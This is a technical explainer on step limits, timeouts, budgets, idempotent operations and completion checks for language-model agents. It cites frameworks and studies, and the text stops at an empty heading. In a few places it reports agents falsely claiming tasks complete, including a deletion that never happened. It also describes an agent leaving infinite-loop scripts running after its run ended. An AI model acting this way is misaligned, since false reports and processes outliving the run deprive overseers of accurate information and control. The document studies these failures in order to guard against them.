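# Step limits, idempotency and terminal-state checks for long-running language-model agents

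## How a language-model agent runs, and three ways a long run goes wrong

A language-model agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, works through a task by choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing the next action. Companies use agents to write and repair code, answer email, search the web and handle payments. A single request can lead to hundreds of actions before a person looks at any of them.

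An agent left alone for that long may never stop, may do the same thing twice, or may stop before the work is done. Engineers have a control for each of these failures: a limit on the number of steps, operations that are safe to repeat, and a check in ordinary code on whether the task is complete. All three controls are older than language models. With a language model, developers may be tempted to rely instead on an instruction such as "never charge anyone twice" in the prompt, the text that the model receives. An instruction is weaker than a rule in code, but how much weaker is partly a question for experiments.

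### The loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, carries out actions the model cannot, such as sending an email or opening a file, when the model's output contains a request for them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other companies' harnesses follow much the same pattern.

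An agent might have to charge three customers, A, B and C, for an invoice, then send the finance team one email reporting that the charges have gone through. The harness first assembles a prompt from the task, standing instructions and a list of the available tools, here one for charging a customer and one for sending email, and sends it to the model. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its inputs, in this case to charge customer A 100 dollars. A's card has not been charged yet. The harness reads the request, contacts the payment service and appends the answer, "paid", to the conversation. Then it sends the whole conversation back to the model, which requests the charge for B. The same steps repeat for C and the email. The model's fifth reply contains no tool call, only a sentence saying that all three customers have paid and the finance team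 has been emailed, so the run ends.

Without the detail, the harness does this:

```
conversation = [instructions, task]
repeat:
    reply = model(conversation)
    append reply to conversation
    if reply contains no tool call: stop
    for each tool call in reply:
        result = carry out the tool call
        append result to conversation
```

A step is one pass through the loop, consisting of one model call and any tool calls it requests. The invoice run takes five steps and makes four tool calls (three charges and an email), each with a side effect, meaning a change outside the conversation. It could take fewer steps, because a model may request several tool calls in one reply. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, a quick question about a folder of files takes two or three steps, while reworking a piece of software can chain dozens of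 tool calls. The documentation calls each step a "turn", but Bolin uses "turn" for everything between the user's message and the final answer, which may be hundreds of steps, so per-turn figures depend on which definition is used.

The model keeps no memory between calls. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes how the company's Copilot command-line agent makes exactly one model call per pass and sends the full history each time. The model's only record of whether customer B has paid is therefore the conversation. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the conversation nears that limit, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that this summary may omit specific instructions from early in the run.

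In this simplest design, the harness decides whether to continue by looking only at the model's latest reply, and it stops at the first reply without a tool call. Bolin describes that last message as the signal of a "termination state" and adds that it may just as well be a follow-up question to the user. Strands Agents, another kit for building agents, also stops when someone cancels the run from outside, the run uses up a budget, the reply hits its maximum length, or a safety filter intervenes. Its documentation describes the ordinary exit, where the model has nothing further to request, as "normal successful termination", even though the loop hasn't checked whether anything succeeded.

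### How long runs last

Most runs are short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, up to early 2026. The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, measured from when Claude started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell slightly. These are elapsed times, so they can't be compared directly with the better-known "time horizons" from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which measure how long a task would take a human.

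Unattended agents can run much longer. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave three agents a range of tasks and added one sentence asking them to work for a set period, from about a minute up to 60 hours. They removed the tasks' usual time limits so that the agent decided when it was done, and kept only a hidden cutoff at twice the longest period requested for that task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 4% of its runs, and on the longest requests it mostly stopped early, at a median of 0.3 times the requested period. Forty-one of roughly 2,000 runs reached the cutoff. Some of those may just have been slow, but something other than the model had to end about one run in fifty. Some punctual runs included idle time. In 14 of 158 Astra runs with classifiable transcripts, the agent appeared to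 finish the task and then slept.

Asking for a longer run in the prompt affects some models much more than others. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked for 16 times as long on the same task, Fable ran only 1.9 times as long, and Astra 12 times. Yet in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, a slightly later Fable used 82 to 88% of its time limit, across limits that varied 128-fold. The kind of work likely explains the difference, since Fable's running time in *AgentTime* also increased far more on open-ended tasks, where there is always something left to improve. If a run ends when the model stops requesting tools, its length can vary greatly with the model and the task.

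Some harnesses keep the agent running even after the model signals that it is done. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), researchers kept coding agents going for tens of hours by automatically replying to each such signal with a request to carry on. After a few hours the agents became less active and often fell into idling loops, so the researchers reset the session every hour. Some commercial agents also run indefinitely. Those in Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) sleep most of the time. An event such as a message or a timer wakes the agent for a short run on the usual loop, after which it saves notes and goes back to sleep.

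### What can happen to the invoices

Suppose the payment service answers the charge for customer C with "pending". The model requests a status check and gets "pending" again, so it requests another. Each check looks sensible on its own, but every reply from the model contains a tool call, so the stopping condition isn't met and the run continues for as long as the payment stays pending. A step limit controls this failure by having the harness count the steps and stop the run at a maximum, whatever the model's reply contains.

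Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, call the general problem an infinite agentic loop and search published code for it. In one of their examples, from a project named Bisheng, a function keeps calling the model as long as the status field of the model's reply reads "tool_calls". If the tool call is a web search, the function adds it to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back. The code's `break` exits only the inner loop over the tool calls, not the outer loop that calls the model. There is no counter or timeout, so the loop ends only if the model produces a different kind of reply. The code shows that a run could go on forever, but a log of one that did would be stronger evidence.

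Suppose instead that all is well with C, but the network drops while the agent is charging B. The payment service takes the 100 dollars and sends a confirmation, which never arrives. The harness waits, gives up and appends "timeout" to the conversation. Many harnesses handle failed tool calls this way. Strands Agents, for example, passes the error back to the model so that it can recover or try something else. The obvious next step is to retry the charge, so the model does, and B pays twice. A step limit doesn't help, because the faulty run is only one step longer than the good one. A more capable model couldn't tell from the conversation whether the charge went through either, because a failed charge and a lost confirmation look identical there. The solution is to make the charge idempotent, meaning that carrying it out twice has the same effect as carrying it out once. Typically, the harness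 attaches an identifier to the request, and the payment service does not act on the same identifier a second time.

Duplicates can also start outside the loop. If somebody double-clicks a button, or a program retries a request that seemed to fail, two runs can process the same invoices. The Python version of Strands Agents lets the caller attach an identifier to a whole run. A second request with the same identifier then waits for the first and receives its result, but only if the first is still running. Anthropic warns of a similar problem with always-on agents. If every source of events can call the agent directly, two events that arrive together can start competing runs. Anthropic recommends a single inbox that records each event and can discard repeats.

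In the last case, the run ends normally even though one payment has failed. The bank declines customer C's card and the refusal is added to the conversation, but the model still requests the email to finance and finishes with the same sentence as in the successful run. That sentence contains no tool call, so the harness stops, unable to distinguish this ending from the successful one. Finance now has an email saying that three customers have paid, when only two have. A check on the terminal state, the state in which a run counts as over, would catch the error. Before accepting the end of the run, code queries the payment service to confirm that there is one charge for each of A, B and C, and checks that one email has been sent.

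People who look closely at agents' work regularly find false reports of success. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, which covers figures OpenAI published on its researchers' use of agents, includes the caveat that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take a person substantial work to correct.

### Runaway agents on a live server

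*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) contains the best-documented cases of agents repeating themselves. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make a handful of agents misbehave. The agents ran around the clock on their own virtual machines, with email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and permission to run commands. In several cases, the agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. For instance, one agent claimed to have deleted confidential information that was still accessible.

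The work on loops began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed stuck replying to each other, and their owner panicked and took one down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages to write more. The researchers then set out to produce a real loop with two agents, Ash and Flux, both running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

The testers' first attempt to make Ash loop failed. They asked it to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, and after about three minutes Ash declared the files stable and stopped. Next they asked it to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch that same file for staleness, so that each check would change the file. Ash wrote two small scripts to do this in the background, announced "Setup Complete!" and ended its own run, but both scripts were infinite loops. When the testers asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash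 correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources, but left the scripts running and offered to build a bigger version.

In a third attempt, Flux was confused for six minutes, mistaking its own messages for a twin's, and then ended the conversation without help. The fourth attempt worked. A researcher who was not the agents' owner told each agent to answer the other's posts with its thoughts and a follow-up question. They kept this up for at least nine days, during which they designed a coordination protocol and Flux scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

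The agents were following an instruction with no stated end, and over nine days they used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), a trivial amount. The arrangement is still worrying, because the consequences would not be trivial if it included a payment tool. A limit on the steps in a single run would probably have stopped neither the conversation nor the scripts. Each reply in the conversation presumably ended one agent's run and started a new run of the other, with the step count reset. The scripts were ordinary programs that kept going after the agent run that started them had finished.

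## Step limits and what they guarantee

A step limit, a maximum number of steps that the harness enforces, is the simplest of the three controls to build. For the invoice agent, it takes a few extra lines:

```
steps_left = 25
conversation = [instructions, task]
while steps_left > 0:
    steps_left = steps_left - 1
    reply = model(conversation)
    append reply to conversation
    if reply contains no tool call: stop and report "finished"
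    for each tool call in reply:
        result = carry out the tool call
        append result to conversation
stop and report "limit reached"
```

Nothing in the model's reply can change `steps_left`. If the payment for customer C stays pending for a week, the agent uses three steps on the charges and 22 on status checks, and then the harness ends the run.

### Why counting ends the loop

Computer scientists prove that a loop ends by finding a variant, a whole number that falls on every pass and can't go below zero. If the variant starts at 25, it reaches zero after at most 25 passes, whatever the model writes.

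The number has to be whole, because a quantity that halves on each pass never reaches zero. It also has to fall on every pass, and a spending limit can fail this second requirement. Docker's *Budget*, part of the Docker Agent documentation, describes a dollar limit named `max_cost`. A model with no price on file, such as one on a company's own server, adds nothing to the total, so a run on that model could loop for ever with its recorded spending at zero, although Docker Agent does show a warning. A token limit doesn't have this gap, since every model call uses at least one token.

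A step limit caps the number of model calls, but a single call can request many actions. OpenAI defines a turn in its Agents SDK as one model call together with any tool calls that result. TanStack's *maxIterations*, a reference page for another agent library, warns that one iteration can still produce many parallel tool calls and recommends a separate check to limit those. An invoice agent with 300 customers could request all 300 charges in a single reply and use one of its 25 steps, so the harness has to count charges separately to cap them.

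The closing message also uses a step, as Anthropic points out in its advice on choosing a maximum. With a limit of four, the invoice agent would charge all three customers and email the finance team, but the run would end in an error because no step was left for the closing message. An error at the limit is therefore weak evidence that the work is incomplete.

### Limits that count something else

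Step limits usually work alongside other limits, which measure different things and stop different failures.

A timeout limits elapsed time. Suppose the payment service accepts the connection for B's charge and then never responds. The harness waits inside the second step, so the step count doesn't increase and the agent uses no tokens. A timeout ends the wait if it can interrupt a step. Docker Agent's `max_time` limits the total time that the agents spend working, but Docker Agent checks this total only between turns, so the limit can't interrupt a tool call that has already started.

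A budget limits tokens or money. If the invoice agent opens a 300-page contract to check each customer's terms, a handful of quick steps may cost more than 25 ordinary ones, and neither a step limit nor a timeout would stop the run. Budgets are slightly inexact. In Anthropic's harness, the cost of a model call is known only from the reply, so spending can exceed the maximum by the cost of one reply, plus whatever any subagents (further agents started by the main agent) spend before they stop. Token limits in Strands Agents are "soft" for much the same reason.

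A retry cap limits the number of attempts at one operation. The code that sends a charge may retry a failed request without going back to the model. If the payment service rejects each request instantly, the code can make thousands of attempts in a minute. These attempts all happen within one step and use no tokens, so a step limit or token budget won't stop them, and a ten-minute timeout would stop them far too late. A cap of three attempts stops them almost immediately.

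A recursion limit usually means a limit on depth. An agent might pass its whole task to a subagent, which passes it to another, and so on. Each agent takes only one step before it delegates, so no agent's step count goes above one. If each agent has its own timeout and budget, those may never run out either. A maximum depth of five stops the chain at the fifth agent.

A step limit is especially useful when an agent keeps checking the status of a pending payment. Each check succeeds quickly, so there is nothing to time out or retry, and no subagent is involved. The checks also cost little. A 50-dollar budget or a one-hour timeout would eventually stop them, but a limit of 25 steps might do so within a couple of minutes.

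The names of these settings can mislead. In LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, developers build an agent as a graph in which functions called nodes do the work and edges determine which node runs next. According to LangChain, the `recursion_limit` setting caps the number of "super-steps" in one run. It doesn't measure depth. Nodes that run in parallel share a super-step, and nodes that run one after another each take their own.

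In LangChain, each model call takes one super-step, and so does each round of tool calls, however many calls the round contains. A limit of 50 therefore allows about 25 model calls. A forum member, pawel-twardziak, worked this out from the source code after another user, nirgi, described a run in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?* that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without reaching a limit of 50. Some add-ons also use up super-steps because they run as separate nodes before or after every model call. With one on each side, the same limit allows only 12 model calls, so installing a logging add-on may halve the number of model calls an agent can make.

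### How limits multiply and tokens build up

Limits at different levels of a program multiply. For example, a second model might review the invoice agent's work and send it back for up to 10 rounds. In each round, the agent may take 25 steps, and the harness may attempt each model call up to 3 times if there are network errors. Together, these modest-looking limits allow 10 × 25 × 3 = 750 model calls, which would take over four hours at 20 seconds each.

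The run still has to end, because a product of finite numbers is finite. But if the outer loop has no maximum, the inner limits don't guarantee that the whole run ends, because another round begins after each 25-step round.

Subagents multiply a limit in the same way if each gets its own allowance. Docker avoids this by giving all the agents in a run one shared budget. It explains that with separate budgets, a run could spend `max_cost × N` just by starting N subagents. A shared step counter would work equally well.

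Tokens grow faster than steps, because the harness sends the whole conversation again with every model call. Suppose that each step adds k tokens and that the original prompt makes up the first k. The first call reads k tokens, the second 2k, the third 3k and the nth nk. The total is

k × (1 + 2 + ... + n) = k × n(n + 1)/2.

With k = 2,000, a run of 20 steps reads 2,000 × 210 = 420,000 tokens, and a run of 100 steps reads 2,000 × 5,050 = 10.1 million. The longer run has five times as many steps but reads about 24 times as many tokens. Doubling a step limit roughly quadruples the maximum number of tokens a run can read.

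In the reviewer example, the model reads 650,000 tokens over 25 steps. Over ten rounds that each start a fresh conversation, the total is 6.5 million, or 19.5 million if every call needs all three attempts and the provider bills each one in full. If all ten rounds share one conversation, the worst case, with the same retries, is about 188 million.

Real runs usually cost less than the formula suggests. Anthropic's harness automatically caches the parts of the prompt that stay the same, such as the tool descriptions, so rereading them is cheaper. Summarising older messages also caps the length of each call. With a cap of 200,000 tokens, a 1,000-step run reads at most 200 million tokens, whereas the formula gives about a billion.

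Splitting the work among subagents also reduces the number of tokens read. Each subagent returns only its final answer to the main agent, so five subagents that take 20 steps each read 2.1 million tokens in total, about a fifth of what one agent reads in 100 steps. This total excludes the main agent's own reading, which should be small if the five answers are short.

### Loops that no limit covers

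A step limit works only if it covers the path that repeats and does not depend on the model's output, since a loop that ends when the model outputs a completion signal may never end. A limit that meets both conditions is an effective bound. Hou and colleagues built a program, IAL-Scan, to find agent code without an effective bound.

They define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering costly or state-growing actions without an effective bound. A feedback path is a route by which results lead back to an earlier point in the program. Costly actions include model and tool calls, while state-growing actions add to something, such as the conversation, on each pass. An ordinary agent loop with a step limit doesn't qualify, however long it runs.

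IAL-Scan reads source code without running it. Finding loops this way takes more than a search for the word `while`, because agent frameworks often hide them. A developer may register a tool in one file and leave the framework to call it later, or connect two LangGraph nodes in a circle without writing a loop statement. IAL-Scan therefore has built-in descriptions of how eight frameworks behave, and it translates each project into a common format that lists the model and tool calls, the conditions that decide whether to continue, the updates to stored data, the exits and the limits.

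The program then joins these facts into a graph. The Bisheng loop calls the model again or stops depending on the status field of the model's reply. Its graph has one node for the loop, one for the model call and one for the addition to the conversation, with an edge from the end of the loop back to its start. The graph also records the exit, but IAL-Scan doesn't accept the exit as a bound because it depends on the status field.

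IAL-Scan then searches for cycles by finding strongly connected components, which are groups of points in which every point can be reached from every other. It ignores exits and limits during this search because a repetition can occur even if one of them later stops it. It also discards cycles that no agent can reach and familiar harmless ones, such as code that pages through search results.

For each remaining cycle, IAL-Scan identifies the condition that controls whether the cycle continues. That condition may depend on fixed code, the model, a tool's result, an error or something outside the program. The scanner then checks whether a limit constrains that condition or the whole region around the cycle. A limit on an inner agent's turns fails this test if an outer reviewer can restart the agent any number of times. Finally, GPT-5.5 reviews the candidates and can remove any that look harmless,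 but it can't add new ones.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub, leaving out tutorials and the frameworks themselves. The code analysis produced 340 candidate failures in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 cut these to 74 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed each report independently and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, so about 92% of the reports were correct. In 65 of the 68, the loop could run up model costs.

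The most common pattern, with 17 cases, is a retry without a maximum. For instance, a program that can't parse the model's answer keeps requesting a new one. Sixteen cases are loops that continue as long as the model requests tools. Another 14 are conversations between agents with no limit on turns, like the nine-day exchange between Ash and Flux. The remaining 21 include cycles in a workflow and agents that delegate work back and forth.

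An example from NVIDIA's `ai-virtual-assistant` project shows how easily this happens. In simplified form, the code does the following:

```
repeat for ever:
    result = model(messages)
    if result has no tool call and no text:
        append "Respond with a real output." to messages
    else:
        return result
```

The developers presumably expected one reminder to be enough. But if the model keeps returning empty replies, the code keeps adding reminders, so each call is longer than the last. The function looks like a LangGraph node. If it runs as one, LangGraph's own limit won't stop the loop, because the entire loop runs within a single super-step. Letting the loop repeat at most three times would fix this.

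LangGraph accounts for 23 of the 68 failures, which is surprising because every LangGraph run has a default step limit. That limit stops cycles between nodes but not loops inside a node. IAL-Scan is supposed to count a framework's default as a bound, so most of the 23 should be loops inside nodes. Hou and colleagues don't break the failures down this way, and some of their "infinite" loops may end at LangGraph's default.

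The study can't show how many loops IAL-Scan missed. For comparison, the researchers had the coding agent Codex search the 264 projects with candidates, and had GPT-5.5 examine their files one at a time. These searches flagged 239 more places, seven of which were real failures. Seven is a minimum because Codex found only 50 of the 68 known failures, GPT-5.5 found only 23, and neither searched the other 6,285 projects, where IAL-Scan had found no candidates.

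GPT-5.5's filtering also varies from run to run. In three runs on the same 340 candidates, it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. The first run, which kept 68, may also have discarded real failures, so the true share of affected projects is probably higher than the reported 0.7% (47 projects). Since IAL-Scan never executes the code, the study does not show how often these loops run away in practice.

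### What the frameworks do by default

Hou and colleagues found the 68 failures even though all the major frameworks offer some kind of limit. Whether an agent has one by default depends on the framework.

| Framework | Setting | What it counts | Default | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | `recursion_limit` | Super-steps in one run | 10,007 | Raises `GraphRecursionError` |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | `max_turns` | Model calls in one run | 10 | Raises `MaxTurnsExceeded` |
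| Claude Agent SDK | `max_turns` | Model calls | None | Returns a result marked `error_max_turns` |
| Docker Agent | `max_cost`, `max_tokens`, `max_time` | Dollars, tokens or working time in one session | None | Stops with a message that names the limit |

LangGraph's default step limit has risen sharply. An older forum post by UK59, *How to set recursion_limit for create_agent (v1)?*, quotes an error message that gives the limit as 25. LangChain lists a default of 10,000 from version 1.0.6 and 10,007 from version 1.1.4. For a simple agent, this raises the maximum from about 12 model calls to about 5,000. If a model call and its tools take ten seconds together, a runaway agent would take about 14 hours to reach the current limit. The limit still ends the loop, but a developer who relies on the default may have a large bill by then.

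Some of LangChain's other pages are out of date. A reference page for a different LangChain package still lists 25 as LangGraph's default. For a graph that hits the limit, LangChain's troubleshooting advice is to pass in a higher one, but the example it gives is 1,000, which would cut the limit by 90% on a current version.

The OpenAI figure comes from a copy of the SDK's documentation hosted by Tessl. Ten model calls are enough for the invoice run but would cut off many coding tasks. OpenAI's *Running agents* explains that the developer can replace the error with a prepared answer, such as an apology for not finishing in time. The calling program then receives that apology as the run's final output. If it treats every final output as a success, it will record a run that the harness cut off as completed.

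The Claude Agent SDK makes this mistake harder to make. It includes the final text only in results marked as successful, so a program has to check how the run ended before it reads the answer. However, the SDK sets no limit by default. Anthropic considers this fine for well-defined tasks but warns that open-ended requests such as "improve this codebase" can run long, and it suggests a budget as a good default for agents in real use.

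Docker Agent also has a step limit, `max_iterations`, but users can choose to continue when a run reaches it, so the limit stops the run only if they decline. They get no such choice with a Docker budget, which they can raise only by editing the configuration file. In LangGraph, a node can check how many steps remain and return its partial work before the limit causes an error, as LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes.

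### What a step limit leaves running

A step limit ends a run only if each step ends. If the payment service never answers, the harness may wait forever in step two with 23 steps left. A step limit therefore needs a timeout on every model call and every tool call. The developer can then calculate the longest possible run. For example, 25 steps with at most 60 seconds for the model and 120 seconds for the tools per step take no more than 75 minutes. In OpenAI's SDK, a developer can set a timeout on an individual tool and have the run raise an error when the tool exceeds it. The charge may still go through after the harness stops waiting.

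The step count also excludes programs that the agent has already started, such as the two looping scripts that Ash left behind. If the harness runs the agent in a container, an isolated environment, the operating system can stop these programs when the harness shuts the container down. Anthropic's harness stops background subagents when a run reaches its budget, but subagents are part of the harness, unlike ordinary scripts.

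The step count restarts with each new run. In the Claude Agent SDK, if a user's message is still waiting when the agent reaches its step limit, the harness starts a new turn for that message and counts from zero. With a limit of 25 and ten messages in the queue, the agent could take 250 steps. The budget, unlike the step count, carries over between messages, so it still limits the total. Flux's scheduled job also restarts the count, but the agent set up the job itself, and the restarts have no set end.

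A limit on depth handles some of these cases. In Bubble, a service for building web applications, a workflow can schedule itself or another workflow. Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection* describes how the service counts the number of times in a row this has happened and terminates any workflow beyond the maximum depth. This stops a workflow that keeps rescheduling itself, but it does little against one that schedules many others at once. If every workflow schedules ten more, a maximum depth of five still allows 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,110 scheduled workflows.

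A more reliable solution is to store the number of remaining steps with the task instead of the run. Every run, including those the agent schedules for later, then subtracts from the same number. Once it reaches zero, the harness doesn't start another run. An agent meant to operate indefinitely can't have a fixed total, so its developer can limit the rate instead, for instance to 500 steps a day.

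## Setting the limit and detecting an agent that is stuck

Any step limit ends the loop, so choosing the number is mostly a question of cost. If the limit is too low, the harness cuts off runs that would have succeeded, and if it is too high, the operator pays for long runs that fail anyway.

Trial runs under a generous limit help to find the balance. Suppose a company tries its coding agent on ten bugs with a limit of 100 steps, at 10 cents a step. Six runs fix their bug, after 12, 15, 18, 22, 28 and 45 steps. Four fail, after 20, 60, 100 and 100. The company can then calculate what the same runs would have cost under tighter limits:

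| | Limit of 100 | Limit of 50 | Limit of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the six runs that succeeded at 100 | 140 | 140 | 125 |
| Steps in the four runs that failed | 280 | 170 | 110 |
| Total cost | $42.00 | $31.00 | $23.50 |
| Bugs fixed | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Cost per fixed bug | $7.00 | $5.17 | $4.70 |

Lowering the limit from 100 to 50 saves $11 without losing any fixes. A limit of 30 has the lowest average cost per fixed bug, but that average doesn't show the cost of fixing the sixth bug. Raising the limit from 30 to 50 fixes that bug for another $7.50, so 50 is the better choice if a fixed bug is worth more than that.

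This calculation is rough. Later steps usually cost more than early ones because the conversation has grown, so cutting off the longest runs saves more money than the table shows. Stopping a run can also leave a task half done. If the harness stops the invoice agent after the charges but before the email, someone has to find out what happened and finish the job. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way under every limit, which may be false if the limit appears in the model's context.

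### What limits did to coding agents

In *More with Less*, Gao and Peng (2025) measured the trade-off on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with tests that check each fix. They first ran three models, all since superseded, without a step limit and recorded how many steps each task took. They then reran the tasks with limits at the 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles of those counts. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the limits were about 64, 52 and 44 steps. After each tool result, the harness added a reminder of how many steps remained.

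The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 100, followed by the cost per solved task, worked out from the total bills.

| Limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75, $7.80 | 63, $6.47 | 62, $5.19 |
| 75th percentile | 71, $6.30 | 65, $1.99 | 57, $3.48 |
| 50th percentile | 63, $6.10 | 52, $1.59 | 57, $2.86 |
| 25th percentile | 60, $5.22 | 26, $1.97 | 49, $2.45 |

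Gao and Peng recommend setting the limit at the 75th percentile, where total costs were 24 to 68% lower than with no limit. The cost of each additional solved task mostly supports this recommendation. For Claude, raising the limit from the 50th to the 75th percentile solved eight more tasks at about $8 each, while removing the limit solved only four more, at about $35 each. GPT 4.1 is an exception, because it solved 57 tasks at both percentiles and the lower limit cost $35 less in total.

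Gemini performed worst under a tight limit. At 19 steps, 63 of its 100 runs produced no fix. Its gain of two tasks at the 75th percentile may be due to chance, because Gao and Peng ran each condition only once. The 68% fall in the bill is too large to dismiss as chance, although the number of steps fell by only 28%. Very long conversations probably made up much of the original bill, because Google charged twice as much per input token for prompts above 200,000 tokens.

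These savings would be smaller in dollars in normal use, because Gao and Peng switched off caching. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, estimate that with near-ideal caching, 98.6% of a coding agent's input tokens come from the cache, and that ignoring caching overstates the cost about sevenfold on average. The number of steps still accounts for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost, compared with 4% for the average size of a tool result.

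Gao and Peng also tested a limit that can grow. The agent started with the 50th-percentile limit and received an extension to the 75th if it hadn't finished. This solved 70, 64 and 59 tasks for the three models, about as many as a fixed limit at the 75th percentile, and cost 12 to 24% less. They attribute the saving to easy tasks finishing cheaply and only hard ones getting the extra steps. But unused steps cost nothing under a fixed limit either. If the model behaved the same under both schemes, the runs would be identical, so the saving must come from the lower number in the reminders or from chance.

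When an agent reaches its limit, the system can also try another approach. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, simulated having a small model try each task first and a large model start afresh if the small one failed or ran out of time. Using recorded runs on 466 tasks, they calculated that this would reduce computing time by 16.4% without lowering the share of tasks solved. Sending each task straight to a model chosen by the task's known difficulty would have reduced it only slightly more, by 17.9%. However, hard tasks take longer with the two-model approach because the user waits for both attempts.

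### How many steps current agents need

Rules of thumb for the step limit go out of date quickly. In *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an early coding agent, GPT-4 took a median of 12 steps on the tasks it solved, and three-quarters of those runs finished within 18. A guide from JetBrains, which makes programming tools, *What Is an AI Agent Loop?*, suggests that fixing formatting might take five steps and that a change across several files can justify 20 or 30.

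Run lengths in Kumar and Pandey's sample of 600 published runs are far above that range. The sample covers two open-weight models in two harnesses, OpenHands and SWE-agent, and the median run took between 60 and 134 steps, depending on the model and harness. In every combination, a limit of 30 would have cut off more than three-quarters of the runs, and a limit of 50 more than half. Some of those runs would have failed anyway, but adopting either limit without trial runs would be a large risk. Zhou and colleagues allowed 250 steps and two hours per task.

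The number of steps also depends on the harness. Qwen3.5 took a median of 97 steps in OpenHands and 134 in SWE-agent, so a limit that suits one harness may be too low for another.

When an agent has several limits, it may reach one of them far more often than the others. *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which coding agents compete over several rounds, allows 30 steps and one dollar per round. Agents almost never reached the dollar limit, but some models often used up the steps. An operator who records which limit ended each run can see which one to adjust.

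JetBrains recommends setting the limit by the task's complexity and using the task's risk to decide what happens when the agent reaches the limit. For work on databases or live systems, it advises a tight limit and a person's approval before the agent continues. But a tight limit is weak protection against a harmful action, because the invoice agent can charge the wrong customer in its first step.

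### Telling the model how much is left

Gao and Peng believe that their reminders made a large difference. Claude solved 60 tasks with reminders at the 25th-percentile limit, and they estimate that it would have solved 24 without reminders. However, they didn't run the agent without reminders. They took the runs with no limit and counted a success as a failure if it had needed more steps than the limit allowed. An agent that the harness cuts off may already have made the right edits, so this method probably exaggerates the benefit of reminders.

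Some practical evidence supports reminding agents how many steps they have used. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) gave agents up to 120 commands per request and included the number used so far in every result. Without this count, the agents tended to use all 120 commands exploring and submit nothing.

Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, ran a more careful experiment that included a placebo. They had Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open-weight model, repair 136 short Python programs, four times each, under different conditions. With only a loose limit of 40,000 tokens, the model succeeded in 73.5% of runs. A cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, reduced this to 53.5% when the prompt didn't mention the cap. The same cap cut the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179.

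Nabi and colleagues found that stating the cap in the prompt raised the success rate to 57.9%, but an irrelevant sentence of similar length, which described the task as one item in a batch of automated evaluations, raised it to 60.7%. A countdown after every attempt did no better than a neutral message in the same place. The gain from stating the cap may therefore be one that any extra sentence would produce. However, they tried only one irrelevant sentence in the prompt, so its wording may have helped for some other reason.

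Search agents seem to gain more from a running count. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave agents up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question and showed them how many of each they had left. Average accuracy rose for all three models on all three sets of questions. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 12.6% to 14.6%. With the count and only ten searches and ten page visits, it reached 12.8%, at 6.8 cents a question instead of 9.9.

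Many of these gains are small compared with the variation between runs, and Liu and colleagues did not include a placebo condition. Their agents also received advice on how to search at different budget levels, so the budget numbers alone may not explain the gains.

The two experiments' results may differ because one limit was looser than the other. Without the count, Gemini used an average of only 14 of its 100 searches, so a reminder that plenty remained could encourage it to keep looking. An agent with enough tokens for two attempts has little to plan, and it can't count tokens as easily as searches. An operator can test whether a countdown helps a particular agent by comparing it with a neutral message under the same limit.

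### Advisory budgets and hard caps

Some providers now offer the countdown as a feature. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an "advisory token budget" for a whole run, which is in beta for several Claude models. The model receives a running countdown of tokens, which is meant to help it prioritize its work and finish with a proper summary. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, says in its description of the setting that it "does not enforce a hard cap".

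A task budget is advisory, so it can't enforce a cost ceiling. Anthropic's page is less clear on this point, because it recommends task budgets to developers who have a predictable cost ceiling "to enforce". Models vary in how closely they follow advisory numbers, as *AgentTime* found when it asked agents to work for a set period.

Anthropic separately offers a hard cap on the cost of a session with its hosted agents, and *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) explains how to set it. The platform itself tracks spending and pauses the session at the cap, whatever the model was about to do. The operator can then raise, lower or remove the cap.

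An advisory limit and an enforced cap work best together, with the advisory limit set lower. For example, an operator might tell the model that it has 80,000 tokens and have the harness stop it at 100,000. The gap gives a model that follows the countdown room to finish its summary, and the cap still stops a model that ignores it.

### Asking the model whether it will succeed

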